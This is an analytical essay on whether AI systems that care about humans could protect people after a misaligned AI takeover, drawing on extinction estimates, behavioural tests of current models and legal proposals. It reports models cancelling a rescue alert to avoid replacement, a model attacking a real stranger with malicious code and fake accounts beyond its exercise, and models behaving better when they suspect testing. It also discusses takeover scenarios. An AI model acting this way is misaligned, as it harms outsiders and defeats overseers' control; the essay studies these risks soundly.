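The history of dog breeding supports Soares and Yudkowsky's view. People have loved dogs for thousands of years, yet over the past two centuries they have bred some into pugs and French bulldogs, many of which struggle to breathe. Breeders did not want dogs to suffer, but their preference for flat faces distorted that concern.

Conservationists also alter the nature they want to protect. New Zealand's government aims to eliminate rats, stoats and possums by 2050 so that native birds can live safely. In 1987 biologists captured the last wild California condor to breed it in captivity. There are now more than 500 condors, but the biologists were trying to save the species and would have captured the bird whatever it preferred. The goal of a law like the Endangered Species Act is met when a species has a secure population. An AI that cared about people the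 way conservationists care about condors might be content with keeping a few thousand people alive.

But people never tried to redesign whales. The whaling ban required whalers to stop killing them, and a strict nature reserve works similarly. People have changed the animals they wanted to live with or eat, and have mostly left alone the ones they wanted little from. This somewhat supports Christiano, who is talking about AI systems that have no particular use for people. Soares and Yudkowsky could fairly reply that nobody has had the technology to redesign a whale.

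When someone objects that people haven't killed all the cows, Soares points out that the number of horses collapsed after the car arrived and people stopped needing them. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. The remaining horses survived largely because some people like horses. Soares agrees that an AI would spare us if it liked having people around more than it liked anything else it could make from the same matter, but he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

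Animals are a poor test of Christiano's claim that helpers consult those they help, because animals cannot say what they want. The human record is not very reassuring. For more than a century, Canada's government and churches took Indigenous children from their families and put them in residential schools. The government had other motives as well, but many of the staff believed they were helping, and they carried on even though parents told them plainly that they objected. Survivors eventually made themselves heard, and Canada apologised in 2008, about a decade after the last school closed.

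### If one AI in ten were good

In a multipolar world, people would not need every AI system to care about them. Soares and Yudkowsky accept this on the If Anyone Builds It website, where they write that one good AI in ten might win people a tenth of the universe.

Bare survival would take only a tiny part of that very large prize, so people might survive even if far fewer than one AI in ten were good, provided that the good ones had some power and the others kept their bargains.

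Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that developers could make an AI care even slightly about people one time in ten, because of how they train AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims directly. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour later, when the system had many more options. Any concern for people would also have to last as the AI redesigned itself and built successors. Soares and Yudkowsky think that getting all this right even one time in ten would require most of the understanding that developers now lack.

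Building more AI systems helps less if they all tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of caring about people in the right way. If the chances are independent, we should expect about ten to care, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 23,000. But if every system comes from the same training method, and that method has a 1 per cent chance of working, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will care. Soares and Yudkowsky's view is close to the second case. AI developers copy one another's methods a good deal, which supports this view, though the methods are not identical.

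### Greenblatt's estimates

In 2025 Greenblatt tried to quantify what would happen to people if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He calls his notes for Redwood Research low-effort and very speculative, but they lay out the steps of his reasoning clearly enough for others to disagree with particular ones.

He starts with how little AI systems would give up by sparing people, which is mainly the delay while they built shelters and moved people into them. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use only a trillionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach, although many people would regard that as death. Leaving the Earth intact would use more than building shelters, but probably still less than a billionth of those resources.

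Greenblatt then estimates the chance that the AI systems would pay:

1. There is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive.
2. There is about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive is not enough, because the AI systems are impatient, or are racing one another, or never get round to it. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 per cent.
3. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources. Allowing for this cuts the 20 per cent to about 15.
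4. Some AI systems may not want to expand quickly at all, which helps a little more.

He concludes that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people in about 25 per cent of cases. He then adds two other causes of death, shown in the table.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 per cent | A large fraction of people die in a further 10 per cent of cases |
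| AI systems that want people dead or drastically altered | 4 per cent | Many people die in a further 4 per cent of cases |
| The takeover itself | 5 per cent, if expansion has not already done so | About a quarter of people die on average |

He puts the total chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. If we combine this with Christiano's 50 per cent estimate, the hopeful side of the dispute implies an expected toll of about a quarter of everyone alive, or some two billion people.

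The 85 per cent includes AI systems that would keep people alive only for a reward, so it is easy to misread. The reward might come from aliens the AI systems meet later, or from distant civilisations with which they trade *acausally*, meaning that each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do, without any contact. An AI that spared people for a reward would be more like a hired agent than a member of a caring minority.

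In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt later separated the two motives. He gave about a 35 per cent chance that AI systems would themselves care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. He gave about a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them a reason to do so, if they care about such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Elsewhere in the discussion, he put the chance of slight kindness at roughly 50 per cent. The relevant estimate for anyone hoping for AI advocates is therefore 35 to 50 per cent rather than 85.

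The estimated chance that a small motive fails seems too low. Greenblatt himself notes that human organisations rarely act on priorities that are tiny, cheap and unrelated to their other work, though he thinks AI systems might do better. The European Union still hasn't banned cages, although a ban would cost it very little. But farmers stood to lose from a ban, while it's unclear which AI systems would lobby against shelters for people.

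### Peaches and apples

One commenter on the Redwood Research notes objected that a slight preference does not lead to a slight share of resources. Suppose a shopper values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. She buys peaches every time, unless she gets tired of them, rather than spending 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer that people survive and still never choose it, because there would always be something it wanted more. People might then get nothing, whereas even a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars.

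A little algebra makes the objection clearer. Let *g* be the value that an AI places on each galaxy and *h* the value that it places on people's survival, and let *c* be the number of galaxies that it loses by sparing them. If it never tires of galaxies, it spares people only if

*h* > *c* × *g*

The total number of galaxies does not appear, so it makes no difference that *c* is a tiny fraction of the total. Now suppose that the AI instead sets aside a fixed share *s* of its *N* galaxies for people. It spares them if

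*s* > *c* / *N*

Here the total matters a great deal. If sparing people costs one galaxy out of a billion, a share of a billionth is enough.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about sunlight. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault can afford to send you $77, but he won't unless he wants to.

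Greenblatt answered that he had always meant the second kind of AI. By slight caring he means that the AI would give up a billionth of its resources, however much it had, and he agrees that a slight preference could be outweighed. He thinks the stronger attitude is fairly natural, since even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics replied that people think this way because they are bad at grasping large numbers, and that training would remove this weakness from a superintelligent system. Greenblatt's answer fixes the definition, but all the difficulty now lies in the 85 per cent figure. The commenter may be right that an AI needs some extra mechanism before small motives affect what it does.

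People sometimes give a slight preference a small share of their resources and sometimes give it nothing. Governments and charities do the first when they budget for nature, and that share can grow as a country gets richer. Shoppers tend to do the second. Someone who cares a little about hens buys the cheaper eggs every week, rather than buying cage-free eggs one week in twenty, which is why slight preferences did little for California's hens until the state held a vote.

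## What tests of current AI models show about concern for others

Christiano and Soares were arguing about systems that don't exist yet, but researchers can at least give current models power over something weaker and observe how they treat it. Several groups have done this, mostly with animals. Developers train models to treat people well and seldom mention pigs, so a model that harms pigs might still spare people. But this also makes animals a useful test, because any concern a model shows for them is less likely to come from deliberate training.

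### Questions about animals

An early test, AnimalHarmBench, which Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues published in 2025, asked models more than 4,000 questions, many of them taken from Reddit. Other AI models then judged whether each answer made harm to animals more or less likely. (Scores under that name need some care. ANIMA, a different and much shorter test, used to be called the Animal Harm Benchmark too, as *Assert, don't describe* (2026) notes.)

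*Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that most models could recognise a statement that discriminated against animals but did not judge it to be wrong. They often went along with such statements about pigs, cows and chickens, but almost always refused when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. On a standard questionnaire, most models showed slightly less prejudice against animals than the average person.

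The same study tested whom models would choose to save. They usually chose one human over several animals, but when an animal was described as more capable than the human, they tended to choose the animal. Models may be ranking creatures by intelligence rather than species. If so, their usual preference for humans offers little reassurance, since later AI systems would presumably rank above humans.

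### Tractors and travel agents

A model can give kind answers to a questionnaire without giving anything up. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would use extra fuel to spare animals. Several of the researchers work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that studies how to give AI systems concern for animals. Nine models each drove two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped, and the model could drive over the animal without penalty or go round it, which usually used 2 units of fuel out of about 200. Every model steered round nearly all the rocks, which damaged the tractor if hit, so the animal deaths were not driving errors.

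The researchers told each model that its crew would be scored partly on morality, but did not define the word. They then ran the same harvest without that criterion.

| Model | Animals run over, with morality mentioned | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4 per cent | 100 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 per cent | 84.6 per cent |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
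| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7 per cent | 100 per cent |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8 per cent | 98.8 per cent |

The models' avoidance of animals depended almost entirely on one item in the instructions, and it was fragile even with that item included. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4 per cent to 39. The models may also have been partly protecting the farmer's property, since GPT-5.6 Sol steered round 99 per cent of the hay bales too, and all nine models ran over wild animals more often than farmed ones.

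A detour usually used about 1 per cent of a tractor's fuel, ten thousand times the millionth that would count as caring slightly. A model that refused to use that much fuel could therefore still care slightly. But about a fifth of the detours used no extra fuel, and some models ran over animals even when they could have taken one of these.

A fair objection is that no pig was ever in danger and the models had identified the scenario as unreal. DeepSeek V3.1's reasoning at one point included the line "it's a game, and the goal is to deliver crops". However, references to games did not predict which models killed more, and the models were instructed to treat the shift as real.

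*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. For example, a customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the model would choose from a list that included a bullfight and several harmless outings. Choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, avoiding harm 64.7 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided it only 19 per cent of the time.

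The comparison with chance is rather harsh, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request. A human travel agent might well sell that customer the bullfight too, but the study has no human baseline. Still, the models could do better. When the instructions presented the company as one that cared about people, animals and places, the share of harmless bookings rose by an average of 48 percentage points.

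The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time. They tended to avoid activities when cruelty made up a large share of the public discussion of those activities. This is weak evidence because it covers only 13 scenarios, but it suggests that a model's concern may depend on whether human campaigners have already drawn attention to an issue.

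### Training a model to care

A developer could try to create an advocate on purpose. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small open model on about 3,000 invented documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on ANIMA, which then had 26 questions, while a version trained on sample questions and compassionate answers scored 40 per cent. The model trained on the documents also became more compassionate towards people, whom the documents did not mention.

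The comparison is imperfect because the first version saw about 27 times as much relevant text as the second, and the same Google model wrote the documents and graded the answers. More importantly, the advantage disappeared after 5,000 further training examples unrelated to animals. Companies do far more late training than that, but they could also use far more documents, so the experiment does not show whether compassion would survive until a model's release. A developer who wanted it to survive would probably have to protect it deliberately.

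### Choosing between people and AI systems

A model might care about weaker creatures and still put AI systems ahead of people. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such priorities in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then worked out a scale of values that would explain the choices. Because a model's answers vary, each outcome has an average value μ and a spread σ. The chance that the model prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 is

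P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.5 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose outcome 1 about 76 per cent of the time. A model that answered at random would not fit any such scale. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same method to study views on schooling, points out that the fit improves as models get larger.

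The scale also implies exchange rates, such as how many lives in one group a model would trade for lives in another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of some other AI systems above that of certain people.

The method behind the original ranking made the model choose between the options. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell re-examined the trade-offs between lives in different countries. When they let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, it mostly did. The ranking may therefore reflect small leanings that appear only when a model has to choose, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o would act on them.

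Researchers at Anthropic tested how models act more directly in 2025, though only in fictional scenarios. They gave 16 models control of a company's email and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. In the most extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs. The scenario was extremely contrived and left the models few other ways to achieve their goals.

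### The model that attacked a stranger

Some evidence of how a model treats real people came by accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and its usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

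Mythos 5 had described its target as a simulated character. If that was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added up to 16 corrections stating or implying that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

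Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 corrections in place. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four corrections were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

Information about the victim did not usually stop the model from attacking. Adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better, although the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI systems will protect people out of concern for them, though it offers some support for relying on rules.

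Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found in the model's reasoning supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which let the task continue. For example, the model concluded that the stranger must be an AI because the stranger's project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to check this.

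Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt someone. Californians show a similar gap between how they vote and what they buy, but those shoppers were at least saving their own money.

### Did newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

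| Model | Company | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32 per cent |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7 per cent |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 per cent |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3 per cent |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0 per cent |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. They also suspected much more readily that they were being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from suspecting a test.

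OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from no attempts by GPT-5.5 to 32 per cent by GPT-6 Astra. That result is hard to interpret too, because in 89 per cent of runs Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results were fabricated. They were, and Astra might behave differently if the target seemed real, but the attacks still broke its instructions.

### How far models differ from one another

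A caring minority can exist only if AI systems don't all have the same goals. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models are remarkably alike, at least in what they write. In its best-known example, models from different companies were repeatedly asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to be variations on just two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined those answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that they did not fall into two groups. They also objected to the original paper's baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, because two poems about time will be more alike than a poem about time and a recipe for soup, whoever writes them. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they left open whether the hivemind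 is real.

Similar metaphors would not prove that models have similar aims. Shared mistakes are somewhat better evidence that models have inherited the same habits. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' stated values also grew more alike as the models became more capable. We would expect this if companies train on much the same text.

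The evidence from behaviour is more mixed. When the prompt mentioned morality, the models driving the tractor ranged from almost never killing an animal to almost always doing so. Without that mention, every model with a comparable result killed at least 84 per cent of the animals it met. The wide range is therefore weaker evidence of diverse values than it may appear, because the models differed mainly in how they responded to a moral instruction.

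A model's developer doesn't reliably predict its behavior either. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from the same developer, but one attempted an attack 200 times as often as the other. Whatever concern a model has for outsiders, its developer can apparently increase or reduce it greatly between versions.

### Why a million copies count as one opinion

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. The copies can do different jobs, but they all have the same learned tendencies, so if the model does not care about people, running more copies won't produce one that does.

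A standard formula from survey statistics makes this more exact. If *n* voters have opinions with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, they carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent voters. For a million identical copies, this comes to 1. Even if the correlation were only 0.1, the million would be worth about ten.

Copies of the same model do sometimes act differently. HarvestBench used a fresh copy for each decision, with no memory of earlier ones, and copies of GPT-5.6 Terra flattened 70 per cent of the hay bales and spared the rest. One copy's reasoning was that a bale was safe to flatten, while another's was that it should avoid damaging the bale. This was variation within one model rather than a split between groups of copies with different concerns, since any fresh copy would have had the same odds of flattening the next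 bale.

Different instructions can make copies of a model behave much more differently, as the mention of morality did. Whoever writes the instructions then creates the difference, so the kinder copies are more like hired agents than a caring minority. Copies might develop lasting differences of their own if they kept separate memories for years or if their owners retrained them, but the tests described here were far too short to detect this.

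### Predicting more powerful systems

None of these models had the power to take what it wanted and ignore everyone else. A model's decision about a detour that uses 2 units of fuel is a poor guide to what a system would do if it controlled a planet's resources, and no experiment can safely test that directly.

It is also hard to predict from a good score how a stronger model would behave. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, not the harm, when it held back. A more capable successor could get past many of those obstacles. Models that recognise tests may behave well only while they think someone is checking. Models can also mistake real situations for simulations, and OpenAI has reported that their reasoning did so in 0.76 per cent of its internal work with them.

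A bad score may become outdated just as quickly, because developers can retrain a model once they know about the problem. Mythos 5.1 is an example, if its improvement is real.

None of these experiments tested whether a model that cares about others can win over one that doesn't. HarvestBench came close, because the drivers could message each other, but the same model always drove both tractors. Pairing GPT-5.6 Terra with GPT-4o mini would be an easy way to test whether a driver that spares animals can persuade its partner to swerve.

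## Whether AI advocates for people could win protections and keep them

A tractor driver that spares animals can ask its partner to swerve but cannot make the partner do it. AI advocates for people would have the same problem on a much larger scale. If a few powerful AI systems cared about people and most others were indifferent, the few would need some way to bind the rest to protections for people. They would also have to stay both caring and powerful for as long as people depended on them.

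### A town of 1,000 AI systems

The example of the invented town that voted on cage-free eggs can be adapted to 1,000 AI systems voting on whether to spare people. In this version, 30 of the systems would protect people without prompting, 600 would accept the burden if every system did, and 370 would refuse it.

If each system acts alone, the 30 can do much more than the 30 shoppers could. Each shopper protected only the hens that laid her own eggs. But if the AI systems are equally powerful, the 30 own 3 per cent of everything, and Greenblatt estimates that keeping everyone alive would use well under a billionth of the total. The 30 could therefore do it with less than a thirty-millionth of their own wealth.

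But they could not pay the other 970 to hold back. If the others' industry boiled the oceans, the 30 could move people into shelters but could not keep the Earth fit to live on. They might even lose the shelters if a stronger system wanted the site. The 30 would therefore need a binding rule mainly to stop the others from doing harm, and would hardly need one to share the cost.

Such a rule would pass by 630 to 370 if each system had one vote. Human elections give each person one vote because a state enforces the result even against the rich and the strong. AI systems that answered to no state would probably weigh votes by power instead, since a rule that the stronger side opposed would not last. The rule would then fail if each of the 370 opponents had more than about 1.7 times the power of each supporter. If each opponent had twice the power, supporters would hold only 46 per cent of the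 total.

If most of the systems are copies of one model, the vote depends on how that model turns out. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 are copies, that all systems have equal power, and that a newly trained model has a 3 per cent chance of caring unprompted, a 60 per cent chance of accepting a shared burden and a 37 per cent chance of refusing. If developers had trained all 1,000 systems independently, the rule would be almost certain to pass. With 900 copies, it has a 37 per cent chance of failing, however the other 100 vote. A single update to the model could also reverse the result. Models from different companies already share many of their mistakes, so the risk might not be much lower even if few systems were literal copies.

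### Peace through trade

To win a binding rule, AI advocates would need institutions that already bind AI systems, and nobody has built those yet. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, is the most detailed proposal for building them. It would let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can.

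Their argument does not require any AI system to care about people. Under present law, a company may switch off or retrain an AI system whose aims differ from its own. A capable system would expect this and have a reason to strike first, and people would have a reason to strike before it did. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these invented payoffs:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
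|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **People leave AI systems alone** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each.

A peace treaty would not solve this, because the loser of a war would have no court left to sue in. Neither would a promise never to switch AI systems off. People would lose roughly what the AI systems gained from it, so the systems would expect people to break it once it became inconvenient.

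Trade is different because both sides gain. People might supply computing power, for example, and receive a vaccine. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than 5,000, the most it could have won by attacking.

That result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the habit of valuing later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth only δ times as much as the one before, the total can never exceed

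3 / (1 − δ)

This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, so a side that discounted each exchange by more than 0.06 per cent would do better to attack, however long trade could have continued. Two sides that traded every second might easily be patient enough to keep trading, but an AI system that expected to become strong enough next year to win a war with few losses might not be.

Peace also requires that people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think this could last well after AI systems surpass people at every job. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people do not run on chips and this leaves more chips to search for primes. If it is short of energy, the argument fails, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein admit that such an AI would have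 a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark".

Restrepo (2025) models what happens to wages once computers can do all economically valuable work. A person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of the economy falls towards zero. People might still earn a decent living, but AI systems would lose a shrinking share of their income if they stopped trading with people, so their incentive to keep the peace would fade.

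Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan would also fail if AI systems grew strong enough to defeat people with almost no losses, or if copies could coordinate easily, so they would give AI systems no right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their affairs private. The plan might still be very useful to a minority of AI systems that cared about people. Trade could lead AI systems to use courts and contracts while people still had something to offer, and these advocates could use the courts later.

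The authors expect little from altruism, citing factory farming and shoppers who will not pay even a small amount to prevent animal suffering. But the gap between how Californians vote and what they buy suggests that shopping habits understate what people will accept once a rule binds everyone. AI systems that care mildly about people may likewise accept more under a binding rule than their individual choices suggest.

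### Law that leaves people out

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to reserve legal protections for themselves, so courts and contracts would not help people. They compare people to a hen whose eggs a farmer takes. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they add that people could not safely join the systems' own agreements. If those agreements relied on a jointly built AI, people could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

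American slavery is a closer precedent than the treatment of farmed hens, because enslaved people could speak, work and bargain. From its founding until 1865, the United States protected property strictly while treating millions of people as property. Most white farmers did not conclude from this that their own land was at risk.

Guive Assadi thinks that AI systems would have more reason to worry. He cites Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to target members of his own congregation. In episode 48 of his podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) objected that AI systems could draw the line between those that produce something and those that produce nothing, and every useful system would then feel safe. Assadi replied that newer systems will make today's useful ones obsolete. The obsolete systems will then be living off their savings,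 as people will be, so he thinks they would not want a norm that lets the strong rob those who produce nothing.

Filan then imagined a world in which AI systems that can never become obsolete do 60 per cent of the work, weaker ones do 40 per cent, and people do none. Assadi thought the strong systems would still not rob people, because doing so might frighten the weaker ones into striking or demanding higher pay. Filan pointed out that the strong systems could seize the weaker systems' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker systems could threaten to wreck the computers first.

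This protection seems real but limited, because it depends heavily on the weaker systems doing 40 per cent of the work. If they did only 2 per cent, the strong could withstand a strike. It also depends on the strong judging their own interests correctly. Assadi argues that the United States harmed itself when it expelled the Cherokee in the 1830s, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers and the wars that followed were expensive. He may be right, but those consequences did not prevent the expulsion.

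The Cherokee also had advocates. In 1832 the missionary Samuel Worcester won a case in the Supreme Court, which ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Soldiers drove the Cherokee out six years later, and perhaps 4,000 of them died. An advocate who wins in court still needs someone stronger who is willing to enforce the judgment.

### Whether kindness would survive competition

Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argues in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* that even a rule that AI systems did enforce might not last. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the first powerful AI systems are fairly nice, that good defences stop any one of them from seizing control, and that they agree to leave the Earth alone. He still guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, and he thinks 80 is unrealistically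 long.

His reason is *selection pressure*, which means that actors that devote less to aims other than expansion tend to gain resources and outnumber the rest. AI systems can easily copy and modify themselves, so sooner or later one will aim to expand as fast as it can. Its descendants will inherit that aim and own more and more. While the solar system has plenty of unclaimed matter, the kinder systems will have enough resources to protect the Earth. Once the unclaimed matter runs out, the greediest systems will compete for what is left.

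Arnold noticed the temptation in himself while playing *Factorio*, a video game in which a stranded traveller builds factories on an inhabited planet. He tried not to harm the natives, but the only oil he could find was under one of their colonies, so he spent a long time looking for another field. His experience illustrates how restraint can suddenly become much harder when someone discovers something valuable under a protected place, though a game proves nothing about AI. American parks were easiest to create on land that nobody expected to want.

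Selection works faster against kind systems that spend more of their income on people. Suppose kind systems spend a share *s* of their income on people and invest the rest, while the others invest everything. Each time the others double in size, the kind systems grow by a factor of 2^(1 − *s*), so their size relative to the others halves after 1/*s* doublings.

| Share spent on people | Doublings until the kind systems' relative size halves |
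|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 |
| One hundredth | 100 |
| One thousandth | 1,000 |
| One millionth | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 180 doublings would turn a kilogram into all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, so growth would stop long before selection noticeably affected systems that gave people a millionth. Systems that gave a tenth would shrink to about 1/260,000 of their original relative size, so on these assumptions a system could safely care about people slightly but could not safely be generous to them.

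The calculation assumes that what a system gives up to protect people stays the same, but in a race it might not. Greenblatt expects a delay of about a month at most. A system that starts a month late stays about 6 per cent smaller than its rivals if resources double every year, but half their size if resources double every month, and a rival could use that larger lead to take the rest. If a rule made every system wait, none would fall behind. Slight concern for people would probably survive ordinary competition, but it might not survive a very fast race in which the systems could not agree to slow down.

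An AI system that cares about people could survive selection by competing as ruthlessly as the others and waiting to help people until it was safe to do so. It would still care about people by then, but they might no longer be alive to benefit.

Values can also change without competition. Assadi told Filan that neither a brain nor an AI system keeps its values in a separate file, so he expects values to drift as new systems replace old ones. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing on its concern for people, that concern would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations, and 100 generations of AI could pass quickly.

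Arnold accepts that AI systems might foresee all this and agree to prevent it. He thinks they would have to act early, because a year's delay could give them the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of years to change. They would also need to police every newcomer, including any that left for another star, as Japan left the whaling treaty. The economist Robin Hanson objects that such an authority would need an absurd amount of power and might prevent a lot of good changes too. Arnold agrees that it would need that much power, and says this is why the problem is hard.

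### How people differ from animals

People can say what they want, so an AI advocate would not have to guess the way Zurich's animal advocate did when he represented a pike. People can also recruit allies themselves. Frederick Douglass, for example, escaped from slavery in 1838 and brought many Americans to the abolitionist cause with his speeches and books.

Unlike animals, people can already sue in their own names, and they own nearly everything. If they kept their savings, they could keep paying hired agents long after their labour had lost its value. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, argues that this wealth will be humanity's only stake once AI systems outcompete people. Company shares, and any income governments pay people from taxes on AI, will be worth something only if today's laws and contracts survive.

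People's largest advantage over hens is that they are still deciding how to train AI systems, whereas hens had no influence on how farmers were raised. If developers can make even some AI systems care about people, people could choose their own advocates before they need them.

Animals cannot build anything that threatens us, but people with enough chips could build a new AI system, perhaps one stronger than those already in power. Even systems that bore people no ill will would therefore have a reason to take away people's chips and laboratories. Deterrence might make this worse. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that AI systems would lose more by attacking people. An AI system that learned of this plan would have a good reason to disable the system before people could use it.

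Advocates might therefore find it much easier to win protection for people who could no longer build AI. An AI system that cared about people might even insist on disarming them, since an AI arms race could kill them. But people would then depend completely on their advocates.

### Rights or care

The forum post *AI welfare vs. AI rights* distinguishes a welfare approach, which protects passive recipients from harm as child protection laws do, from a rights approach, which lets people control their own lives and property. It argues that articulate and capable AI systems should have rights because they will resemble adults more than animals or children. In a world run by AI systems that far surpassed us, the same reasoning could favor giving humans welfare protections instead of rights, since human adults might look like children by comparison.

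A commenter on Arnold's post thinks the best people can expect is to be house pets, with owners of varying quality who gradually breed them to be more pleasing. In the commenter's example, a family may adore its dog, but nobody asks the dog whether it wants to be spayed or whether the family should move house.

People could lose control of their lives to those acting for them, even though they can speak for themselves. In 2008 a California court placed the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship, a kind of guardianship. For 13 years other people controlled her money and much of her private life, while she released albums and performed in Las Vegas. She could not choose her own lawyer until July 2021, and the conservatorship ended four months later.

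She lacked the power to dismiss her guardians. People under AI protection would be in a similar position if they had only one advocate, however kind. With several, they could drop one and turn to another, provided the others would enforce the choice. Advocates with different views of what is good for people would also be more likely to notice one another's mistakes.

A mixed arrangement seems more plausible than either extreme. People might decide where to live, whom to marry and how to govern their towns, while AI systems decided who could have weapons or build new AI. Many people would accept that if the alternative were extinction, though AI systems would still act as their guardians on the questions that mattered most to their future.

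### What people could arrange now

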